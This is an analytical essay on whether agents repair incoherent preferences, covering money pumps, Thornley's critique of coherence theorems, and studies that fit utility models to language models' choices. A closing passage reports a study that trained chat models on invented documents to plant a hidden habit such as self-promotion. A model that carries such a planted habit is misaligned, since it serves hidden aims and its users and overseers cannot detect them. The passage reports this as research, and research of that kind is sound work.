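Expected utility theory may seem to close this gap. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Representation theorems prove that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, including transitivity, some combination of probabilities and utilities reproduces them exactly when gambles are ranked by expected utility. In the standard theorems, the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from their scale.

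Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that being able to represent an agent's preferences with probabilities and utilities doesn't show that the agent has them in its head. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. In their main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes that a certain plan would do so, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

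The uniqueness also holds only among probabilities combined by the expected-utility formula. Suppose one agent values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability p and adding the results. Another agent has confidence p² in each outcome and does the same calculation with the square root of its confidence. For a coin toss that gives a prize worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, the first agent gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second gets √0.25 × 10 = 5. Their values match for every gamble, so they always make the same choices. But the second agent's confidence in heads and in tails adds up to 0.5, so it isn't a probability, and the agent doesn't use the expected-utility formula.

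One could reply that the agents differ only in notation, like a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer. The philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed in 2000 that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those shared by every representation of its preferences. On this view, an agent may really think rain is more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda gives up too much by dismissing the sizes of differences in confidence. People hardly need to deliberate before betting that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than that George W. Bush is an alien. They need to think harder about whether to bet on Bush or Dick Cheney being one. How much more confident they are in one proposition than the other presumably helps explain how long they deliberate. If so, the sizes of these differences have effects, even where the choices alone don't reveal the sizes.

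The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that an agent's preferences can be represented in other ways, but holds that the expected-utility representation is probably the best explanation of them. Choosing the best explanation is reasonable, but which one is best depends on the alternatives and on what else we know. Meacham and Weisberg note that models such as cumulative prospect theory, which weighs probabilities unevenly, predict people's choices better than expected utility does. Even for an agent whose preferences do meet the theorem's conditions, they see no evidence that the theorem's numbers would describe what goes on in the agent's mind.

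They also warn against defining utility as whatever the theorem returns. Every agent the theorem covers would then maximize expected utility by definition. One could still discover that an agent's choices meet the theorem's conditions, but saying that they do so because the agent maximizes utility would explain nothing.

### Two agents with the same record

The simplest case for comparing the three views involves no gambles. Two agents choose between pairs drawn from ten options. The list agent stores one ordered list and takes whichever option is higher on it. The table agent stores a separate answer for each of the 45 pairs and looks it up. Its designer copied the answers from the list agent, so the two always choose alike and neither agent's choices form a cycle. Every fitting method gives them the same ordering and the same perfect fit.

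The three views hardly disagree while both agents face only these ten options. A behaviorist says that the agents have the same preferences over the options. Both agents show the same pattern by Dennett's test, because specifying a ranking of the ten options takes about 22 bits, while listing the 45 answers takes 45 bits. The table agent shows the pattern even though its table is, in effect, Dennett's bit map. Even Dietrich and List say that when choices are perfectly consistent and only a ranking may be used to explain them, one might regard the status of preferences as a mainly metaphysical question.

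The two agents handle a new option differently. The list agent must decide where to put it in the list, and that one decision determines all ten new choices. The table agent needs ten separate answers. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers avoid a cycle, so if it tosses a coin for each answer, it has about a 1% chance of avoiding one. A change in incentives poses the same problem. If someone attaches $10 to the fifth option, the list agent can move that option up the list once. The table has no entries for "fifth option plus $10", so the table agent must either ignore the money or find nine new answers.

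Damage also affects them differently. If an accident swaps the top and bottom options on the list, 17 of the list agent's 45 choices reverse, but they still contain no cycle. If an accident reverses one random entry in the table, only one choice changes, but this creates a cycle unless the two options were next to each other in the ranking, so it happens 80% of the time. A new ordering will therefore fit the damaged list agent's choices perfectly, but usually not the damaged table agent's.

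Suppose someone persuades both agents to reverse their choice between the third and seventh options. The list agent can't change that choice without changing others. If it moves the third option to just below the seventh, it also reverses its choices between the third option and the fourth, fifth and sixth. The table agent can change only the one entry, and it will then choose the third option over the fourth, the fourth over the seventh, and the seventh over the third.

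Neither agent repairs an inconsistency here. The list agent never had one, because a single list can't contain a cycle, and the table agent has no way of detecting the one it now has. To repair one, an agent needs preferences that can conflict and a process that responds when they do, such as a routine that searches the table for cycles and changes an entry when it finds one. Before any revision, a table agent with that routine would have had the same perfect record as the other two.

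### What each view must concede

Gul and Pesendorfer's definition covers what an agent would choose, including from pairs that nobody has offered it. If the list and table agents would treat a new option differently, then on a behaviorist view they already have different preferences, despite their identical records. So a behaviorist must accept that a record is only a sample of the choices that make up a preference. Damage is harder for a behaviorist to account for, because they can say that the agents' preferences differ after the accidents, but not that those preferences differed beforehand in how easily an accident could make them inconsistent.

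An interpretivist also needs the pattern to continue beyond the sample. Dennett describes each picture in his example as "a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data", and his observers bet on data they haven't seen. An ordering that predicts the 45 original choices but fails for new options is a narrower pattern than one that predicts both. Researchers can test whether an ordering extends to new options by offering the agent more choices. Dennett doesn't require the agent to store the ordering, just as a bird's wing can follow the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. He could therefore attribute the ordering even to a lookup table, if it covered every option the agent will ever meet.

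Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. This test might not rule out the table agent either, since a short program could recover the ranking by counting how many of the 45 entries favor each option.

A mentalist has to concede that choices from the ten options provide no evidence about which agent stores a list. If the table is large enough, any evidence would have to come from something other than choices, such as measurements inside the agent. Dietrich and List also identify preferences partly by their role in motivating action, and they deny that only brain processes can explain choices. Each entry in the table motivates one choice, so a mentalist of their kind may have to say that the table agent has 45 separate preferences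 rather than none.

All three views must also distinguish a change in a pattern from a better description of it. Brown makes fewer errors than Jones on the same data because Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise. Likewise, the Thurstonian model fitted our agent's choices better than Bradley–Terry did, although the choices were the same. Anyone who equates coherence with fit would have to say that the agent became more coherent when the analyst changed models. Dennett's own view avoids this, because he holds that a pattern is there before anyone finds it.

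To show that the pattern itself has changed, an analyst has to ask the same questions in the same proportions at two different times and measure the fit the same way. Suppose the agent chooses C over A 60 times out of 100 in March and 40 times out of 100 in June, while its other choices stay the same. If its tendencies hadn't changed, a difference at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time, so the analyst can reasonably conclude that the agent's choices have changed and no longer form a cycle.

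A behaviorist or an interpretivist could call that a repair, but a mentalist would also ask whether the agent now thinks A is better or has only formed a habit. The difference can affect later choices. Suppose the agent is offered a fourth car, D, that is almost identical to C. It will probably choose A over D if it has come to judge A better than C, but D if it has only formed a habit of taking A when C is the alternative.

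## Why coherence arguments predict that an agent will repair its preferences

Conflicting preferences can cost an agent something even if it never notices them. Coherence arguments start from this cost and end with a forecast about capable agents:

1. If an agent's preferences conflict, some series of trades will leave it with less of something it values and nothing in return, although it wants each trade when it makes it.
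2. A sufficiently capable agent doesn't let this happen.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent acts on a single utility function.
4. So an agent that starts out with conflicting preferences will remove the conflicts as it becomes capable.

Most of the debate concerns whether advanced AI will maximize expected utility. The separate forecast that an agent will repair its preferences needs more support, because an agent might stop losing things without changing its preferences.

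### The money pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a standard example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free. The customer accepts both offers and has the mushroom slice again, but one penny less.

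Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. Here the customer could have kept both the slice and the penny. Philosophers call the series of trades a money pump, because the seller can keep repeating it. If a topping isn't worth a penny to the customer, we can imagine higher stakes. The loss can also happen without a cunning seller. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from Steve Omohundro, a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

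Yudkowsky says of the example, "We haven't said how I ought to sort out my inconsistent preferences." Any of at least six consistent rankings of the toppings would stop the loss. A customer who prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom pays the penny, accepts the onion slice and refuses the last swap. One who prefers pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion pays the penny and keeps the pineapple. One who prefers mushroom to onion and onion to pineapple never pays.

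Each of these three customers has reversed just one of the original preferences, so even the smallest repair could lead to any of three dinners.

### From pizza to expected utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem behind these arguments. According to the theorem, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences among gambles meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. The fourth, independence, requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the two gambles are otherwise identical.

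People often break the independence condition. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, a famous choice experiment, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If u is the utility of each prize and winning nothing counts as zero, these preferences require

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million)

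0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives the reverse of the first, so no utility function fits both.

A trader can profit from this too, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss. Suppose heads pays nothing and tails gives the person the certain million. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to replace the certain million with the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to switch back, so they have spent two cents to end up where they started. If it lands heads, they have spent one cent for no benefit.

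Again, the agent can become consistent in more than one way. Yudkowsky suggests asking whether a further $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million. If it would, he recommends going for the $5 million both times, and if not, the $1 million both times.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the theorems cited in coherence arguments do not support the first step. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent that violates any of four conditions can't be represented as maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't follow that the agent will lose anything.

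Thornley finds similar gaps in the other theorems. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky describes as the real argument, shows that a policy is dominated unless it maximizes expected utility. But its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so the theorem can't be a reason to expect capable agents to have such preferences.

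The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent trades. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A trader might then persuade them to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later the album for the egg alone, leaving them a dollar poorer.

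A person can prevent this loss by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Here, the person has given up the egg and the dollar, so they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley argues that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, it can follow this rule without acting against any of its preferences. It would then avoid the loss without maximizing expected utility.

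### The reply, and what it leaves standing

In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied with a short theorem of the kind Thornley had said was missing. The theorem assumes that an agent has a fixed price for moving from any situation to any other. A customer might pay 3 cents to go from mushroom to pineapple, 2 cents to go from pineapple to onion, and 1 cent to go from onion to mushroom. A trader can then collect 6 cents each time the customer goes around the cycle. So an agent that nobody can exploit this way can't have cyclic preferences.

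Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. An agent without cycles can still have gaps, so it may not maximize expected utility. Shah thought it reasonable for an informal summary of a theorem to omit an assumption such as completeness. Shah also agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because that requires a separate argument that an AI will have goals. Yudkowsky replied that a trader could exploit gaps by swapping the options in whichever direction completes a money pump, but Thornley's rule blocks those swaps.

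The case against cyclic preferences still holds after this debate, and a fitted ordering can't show those cycles. But Shah's theorem assumes that the price an agent will pay for a swap never depends on its earlier swaps. If the price can depend on them, an agent can keep its cycle and still avoid a loss.

One way is to plan ahead. If the pizza customer knows all three offers in advance, they can see that they would trade onion for mushroom at the end. Accepting the onion slice would therefore mean getting mushroom back. They prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they keep the pineapple slice.

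Planning ahead doesn't protect a customer from every seller. Suppose a customer with no slice can buy onion for a penny. If they decline, they can have pineapple for free, and if they decline that too, they can have either mushroom or onion for free. At the last stage they would choose mushroom. They prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they would take pineapple at the stage before. But they prefer onion to pineapple, even at a penny, so they buy the onion at the start, although they could have had it for free by declining twice.

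Thornley's rule would save the customer in both cases, but in the second, where the preferences form a cycle, it requires the customer to act against some of them. In the original pump, the customer refuses onion because they have already given up mushroom, which they prefer to onion. In the second case, they decline the first two offers and take the free onion slice at the end. This means keeping pineapple when they prefer onion, and taking onion when they prefer mushroom.

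The customer has learned to trade more carefully, but their preferences among toppings have not changed. If an analyst asked about each pair separately, and the customer had no earlier offers to remember, the answers would still form a cycle.

### What would make an agent change

Even an agent that is losing money may not repair its preferences. In a summary for AI Impacts, Katja Grace lists four conditions that must hold, at least roughly, for an incoherent agent to change without outside intervention.

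The agent has to be able to detect the conflict, which can be difficult because a cycle is a relation among several preferences that the agent may not have easy access to. Wavering makes it harder. In any one round of three choices, the agent with the 80, 80 and 60% shares produces a cycle only 40% of the time, while the agent with the same Bradley–Terry scores but no cycle in its tendencies still produces one 24% of the time. Either agent would learn very little from one cyclic round, so it would need to remember and compare many choices.

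The realistic chance of a loss must also be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. If nobody offers the agent trades in an order that exploits its preference cycle, it loses nothing from the cycle, and looking for it takes time the agent could spend on something else.

The possibility of loss must then motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. A language model that only answers questions can't edit the parameters that produce its answers. Its developers can, and Grace notes that similar conditions might apply to an outside party with power over the agent. But developers may just want the model's preferences to match their own, and coherence might then be a by-product.

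### A reason to become less coherent

The condition about motivation raises a puzzle, which Grace has also discussed separately. The pizza customer has lost a penny for nothing, but they have also paid only a penny for three swaps they considered improvements, which looks like a bargain. It is unclear why they should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

Grace also describes an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. It will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and it is just as willing to trade in the opposite direction. It can move between very different amounts of money through such trades without minding any of them, so it is in effect indifferent among all those amounts and everything else it compares with money. Such an agent could equally judge that it would be better to become more coherent or less coherent.

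The customer can conclude that three improvements add up to an overall improvement only by chaining preferences together, which relies on transitivity, the condition that their preferences violate. They can directly compare a mushroom slice and a penny with the same slice and no penny, and they prefer to have the penny. This gives an agent that trusts direct comparisons more than chains a reason to repair its preferences. It is only a partial answer, because an agent that trusts chains has a reason to go on paying, and being capable doesn't obviously rule that out.

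Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, leaves the question open but guesses that incoherent creatures often do want to reform in practice. Elsewhere, Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent to everything and seem to become more coherent over time.

### The case for a weak pressure

Grace still expects coherence arguments to have some effect, because they describe incentives that agents can respond to without knowing the arguments. An agent may have reason to reform itself, and its designers may have reason to make it more coherent. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones.

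An agent that reforms itself has resolved its own conflict, but training could remove a conflict that the agent never noticed. Competition could make a population more coherent by eliminating the incoherent agents, without changing any of the survivors.

In one of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you could have had for $5. The assistant wants you to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but it gives these aims different weights in different comparisons. Because it prefers to keep money, it has a reason to change the policy that wastes money, and the natural way to do that is to make those weights consistent.

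Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their earlier selves, but with less conflict. The creature that came to value one red ball at twelve blue ones was much less likely to start wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls, or a dolphin ride. A reformed agent should also get more done, much as two people who want to go to different places cover more distance if they stop taking turns driving.

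Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses. The pressure can't be overwhelming, because people still contradict themselves on the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. This is limited evidence about AI, since Grace also notes that well-designed computers have quickly achieved things that took humans just as long. The pressure needed depends on how easily an agent can change, and an AI might change more easily than a person.

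### Which repair the argument favors

Suppose all four of Grace's conditions hold and the agent decides to remove its cycle. Having to resemble its earlier self rules out the dolphin, but the creature with the red balls could just as well have settled on eleven or fourteen as on twelve.

The agent that was choosing among three cars has even more freedom. If it adds up each car's scores for speed, safety and beauty with equal weights, the cars tie at six points each, so any change in the weights breaks the tie:

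| What the agent does | Totals for A, B and C | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Counts speed double | 9, 8, 7 | A, B, C |
| Counts safety double | 7, 9, 8 | B, C, A |
| Counts beauty double | 8, 7, 9 | C, A, B |
| Ignores speed | 3, 4, 5 | C, B, A |
| Ignores safety | 5, 3, 4 | A, C, B |
| Ignores beauty | 4, 5, 3 | B, A, C |

The agent can arrive at any of the six possible rankings by weighing its motives together or dropping one of them. All six protect it equally well from the money pump, so the wish to avoid sure losses gives it no reason to choose one over another.

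The agent could instead reverse its weakest preference. If the weakest is the one it acts on least often, that is C over A, and reversing it gives the ranking A, B, C. But the preference the agent acts on least often need not be the one it cares about least.

The agent could also leave a gap in its preferences. Each car is the best of the three on one feature, so the agent might conclude that none is better than another overall. It would still prefer any car to the same car at a higher price, and with Thornley's rule it would never pay to trade its way back to the car it started with. No utility function would represent these preferences, but an analyst who forced the agent to choose could still fit an ordering to its picks.

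Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to resolve its conflicts by the preferences it has at the time. That doesn't determine which of the six rankings the agent will adopt, because each one goes against at least one of its current preferences. Grace suspects that there may be no well-defined right way to correct incoherent preferences, and that what an agent does will depend on its design. So an analyst needs to know how the agent works to predict the repair, and the coherence argument doesn't provide that information.

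### Where a better fit could count as evidence

According to the coherence argument, capable agents will act on one utility function. If a single preference ordering fits the choices of more capable systems better than those of less capable ones, that prediction has passed a test. To conclude that agents repair their preferences, one also has to infer that the better fit shows more coherent preferences, and that the preferences became coherent because an agent resolved its conflicts.

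Mazeika and colleagues make the first inference explicitly. They call preferences coherent when these are complete and transitive, and write that a good fit "indicates that the preferences are coherent, and reflect an underlying order". From this and other evidence, including measurements inside the models, they conclude that language models have "genuine internal utilities". But they don't appeal to money pumps or claim that any model noticed a conflict and repaired it.

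Yudkowsky reasons in the other direction, from the absence of visible losses to how an AI would look to us. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, his spending must look as if he had put a consistent price on a life, except where an option is too large for the budget. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000 and sees nothing in between, a price of $510,000 fits his choices as well as one of $590,000. He may never have thought of a price, and may just have rearranged the spending until he couldn't see how to save anyone else.

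Grace argues that you can't tell whether an agent's choices are coherent from how they look. Grace reads Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* as resting on the point that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground could be said to want exactly those twitches. Grace replies that the creature is coherent only if it really has such preferences. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off eventually, because the couple in it has a conflict to resolve.

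None of these writers infers from a better fit that an agent has repaired its preferences. Anyone making that inference would have to rule out other explanations for the better fit, including training in which the agent never noticed a conflict between its preferences.

A good fit doesn't even show that an agent avoids sure losses. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces almost exactly the percentages of the agent that chooses A over B 57% of the time. Suppose that agent has B, and a trader offers it A for a penny, then B back for another penny. If a penny is too little to affect its choices, the agent accepts both offers about 25% of the time (57% × 43%) and ends up with B again and two cents less. A trader who keeps making these offers will eventually collect, even though the agent's tendencies contain no cycle. To test whether an agent avoids such losses, an analyst would have to offer it the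 trades in sequence and let it remember the earlier ones.

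## The finding that utility models fit larger language models better

Mazeika and colleagues reported in February 2025 that a single ordering fits a language model's choices better when the model is more capable, as the coherence argument predicts. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. Both studies compared different models, so neither could show a model repairing its preferences.

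### How the 2025 study worked

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 one-sentence outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers therefore asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and pooled the answers. A model that chose the kayak in 18 of the 20 answers had a 90% preference for it.

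The researchers asked each model to compare 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, or about 7%. They started with random pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then chose each new batch mainly from pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few questions, and refitted the utilities after each batch. They report that this gave higher accuracy than the same number of random questions.

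The fitted Thurstonian model had 1,000 adjustable numbers, two for each outcome. Its held-out accuracy was the share of random pairs of outcomes for which it correctly predicted the language model's more frequent choice.

They repeated this for 18 open-source and five proprietary chat models. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, so "larger" here mostly means "better at MMLU".

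### What the fits showed

Held-out accuracy rose with MMLU score, with a correlation of 0.76. The final version of the study, from later in 2025, also compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with a simulated chooser that answers at random:

| Measure | Random chooser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |

Confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in a pair. The random chooser scores above 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues read rising confidence as a sign of completeness, but add that confident preferences could still be "merely random arrangements".

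Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. The rate of cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas coin-toss choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was higher. They give it as a logarithm, −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the base is 10. With the same base, the rate for their random chooser is 33%, so they must count cycles somewhat differently from the simple method that gives 25%.

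Other tests compared the utility fitted to a gamble with the expected utility of its outcomes. If a model's utility is 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing, for example, its utility for a 50% chance of $100 should be 0.5. The errors shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was weaker, at −0.68, when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. The utility of that outcome was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

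More capable models also tended to value actions according to their likely outcomes. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and each choice gives him a different chance of being promoted or burning out. The values of actions matched the values of their likely outcomes much less closely when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

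The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 37% of the time.

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typos, reworded them or changed the labels.

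Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and become more coherent as the models get larger. They base this on how well the utility models fit, and also on the gambles, the open questions and measurements inside the models. In the February version they wrote of "genuine internal utilities", but they dropped "genuine" from the final version.

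The models' choices come much closer to a single ordering than random answers would, and stronger models' choices come closer still. The results don't show how the stronger models came to be that way.

### Models that had to do what they chose

One could object that answering "A" has no consequences for the model, so Wang and colleagues required models to follow through on their choices. In three experiments, they tested 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

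In the first experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, then completed the version it chose. In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer. The 200 questions covered ten categories and came mostly from the website Quora, and the researchers showed each model 900 pairs. In the third, the model chose between two work assignments and had to start the one it chose. The researchers used 720 pairs of assignments from GDPval, a collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. The software cut the model off after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, but the researchers didn't tell it about this limit before it chose.

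The researchers put the options in random order and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(first) − u(second) + α))

If α is above zero, the model favors whichever option comes first. The fit can then separate the effect of position from the options' scores.

The models shared many preferences. They avoided tedious work more than creative work of the same length. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. Professional and technical work assignments usually ranked high, and real estate ones low.

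Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices rather than the fitted scores. On the Quora-style questions, preferences became stronger and cycles became rarer as capability rose. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. This result doesn't depend on their choice of capability index, since six alternatives, including release date, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. For the work assignments, the six alternatives gave weaker correlations, from −0.41 to −0.63.

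The order in which the options appear accounts for some of this. Between two equally attractive work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first at odds of 257 to 1. If the order is random, a model that always takes the first option makes cycles 25% of the time, the same rate as a model choosing at random. When the researchers left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation for the questions weakened only to −0.60, with 14 models remaining. For the work assignments it weakened to −0.25 with 13 models, a result that chance could easily produce.

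Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whether or not position caused them. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent the choices are. The cause matters for preference repair, though, because a model that stops favoring the first option hasn't resolved a conflict between two things it values. The trend in the work assignments is therefore weak evidence of repair, but the trend in the Quora-style questions is harder to explain by position alone.

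### When "always A" counts as indifference

Mazeika and colleagues dealt with order effects by averaging over both orders of the options. Suppose a model is choosing between a car and $3,000, and it always picks whichever is labeled A. Its 20 answers split evenly between the two, so the analyst records a 50% preference, which means indifference.

Averaging over both orders improved the fit, with markedly higher held-out accuracy across a wide range of models. The analyses with and without averaging used the same answers from the models and differed only in how the researchers combined them.

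The researchers argue that averaging recovers the models' preferences. They say a model with no preference still has to give a letter, and has learned to express indifference by always answering "A". Their main example is GPT-4o, which answered "A" in both orders when it chose between a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when they offered $10,000, and the car in both orders when they offered $1,000. GPT-4o was therefore responding to the options as well as to their position, and it answered "A" in both orders when the car and the money were close in value.

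But closely matched options aren't necessarily equal. Suppose a model scores the car at 1 and the $3,000 at 0.8, adds 0.5 to whichever comes first, and picks the higher total. With the car first, the car wins by 1.5 to 0.8. With the money first, the money wins by 1.3 to 1. If $10,000 scores 2 and $1,000 scores 0.3, this model gives the same answers as GPT-4o in all three cases. Averaging over the two orders makes the model look indifferent between the car and $3,000, even though it scores the car higher.

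A small change in the money could help separate these possibilities, but the jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large to do so. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000 but prefers more money to less, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, then either the option's position is overriding a small preference or the model has a preferential gap, like Thornley's person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

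*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 models stating their preferences could answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing an option. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were one of these neutral responses. This supports Mazeika and colleagues in one respect, because it suggests that a forced choice often hides the lack of a clear preference. But "depends" doesn't mean that the options are equally good, and a model that gives this answer may have no overall ranking that an average could recover.

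The same result makes the rise in confidence harder to interpret. A model that picks the same outcome in all 20 forced answers might have said "depends" if that had been an option. In an experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), for instance, a ranking of lives by country appeared when the scale had no neutral point, but the scores were more uniform when it had one.

### Which pairs the analyst asks about

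Adaptive sampling is efficient if a model's choices follow one ordering. The analyst learns little from asking whether a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact, so most questions should go to close pairs. But if the choices contain cycles, the fitted ordering depends partly on which questions are asked, as it did for the agent choosing among three cars. In the 2025 study, each batch of questions depended on the answers to earlier ones, so two models with the same tendencies could have received different questions and ended up with different orderings.

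The accuracy figures are more reliable, because Mazeika and colleagues tested the fits on random pairs of outcomes. But most random pairs are easy to choose between. Two outcomes picked at random from a ranking of 500 are 167 places apart on average, so both accuracy and the cycle rate mostly reflect choices between outcomes the model values very differently.

Suppose a model follows a ranking of the 500 outcomes whenever two are more than 25 places apart. For each closer pair, it always gives the same answer, which was originally set by a coin toss. About 10% of all pairs are that close, and the ranking gets half of them wrong, so it predicts the model's choices with about 95% accuracy. Only about 0.4% of the sets of three outcomes form a cycle. This model would beat GPT-4o's accuracy and fall below the 1% mark for cycles, but its fixed answers would still contain about 74,000 cycles.

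No one has shown that real models are like this, but the two headline figures can't rule it out. Accuracy on close pairs alone would be more informative, as long as the analyst repeated each question often enough to tell whether the model answers it consistently.

The fitting procedure also has an optional last step, in which the analyst adds labels for pairs the model never saw. If the fitted utilities predict a choice with enough confidence, the analyst records the prediction as if the model had made that choice, then fits the utilities again. Suppose an analyst asked the car-chooser only about A and B and about B and C. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to those answers would predict A over C with 94% confidence, so the analyst would add that label, even though the agent usually chooses C over A.

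Labels like these come from an ordering and can't contradict it, so they make the expanded record look more consistent than the agent is. They don't directly inflate held-out accuracy if the analyst tests only on the agent's real answers.

### Comparing models and following one model

Each point on the curve from the 2025 study is a different model, and the models differ in size, training data, developer and release date. The curve shows how coherence varies among these models, not that any of them became more coherent.

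In Wang and colleagues' sample, the more capable models also tended to be the ones that could reason, meaning that they could write out intermediate thoughts before answering. The six least capable models all answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all reason first. Models that could reason had smaller position biases. When two work assignments were equally attractive, their average bias amounted to choosing the favored position 64% of the time, compared with 92% for the other models. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may let a model consider both options more fully. If so, part of the trend they found reflects how the models answer rather than what the models prefer.

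They also had no access to base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. So they couldn't tell which stage of training produced the preferences, and they don't claim that capability causes the trends.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, followed individual models through a change. They trained finished chat models on invented documents describing a hidden habit, such as promoting themselves or bringing up animal welfare. Before and after, they asked each model to choose between pairs from the same 500 items and fitted a Thurstonian model. They report decisiveness, which is 0 if every fitted preference is 50–50 and 100 if every one is certain. The results below are averages over four habits:

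| Model | Decisiveness before | Decisiveness after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 80.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 |

Capability here is an average score on tests of knowledge, science, following instructions and using software tools. It fell by about six points in each model, while decisiveness fell by about half. Capability and decisiveness rise together across models, but within a single model decisiveness can change a great deal while capability hardly changes.

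Decisiveness fell less when Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of each model on the same documents and then added the resulting changes to the finished chat model. It fell to 44.5 for Qwen and 73.3 for Llama.

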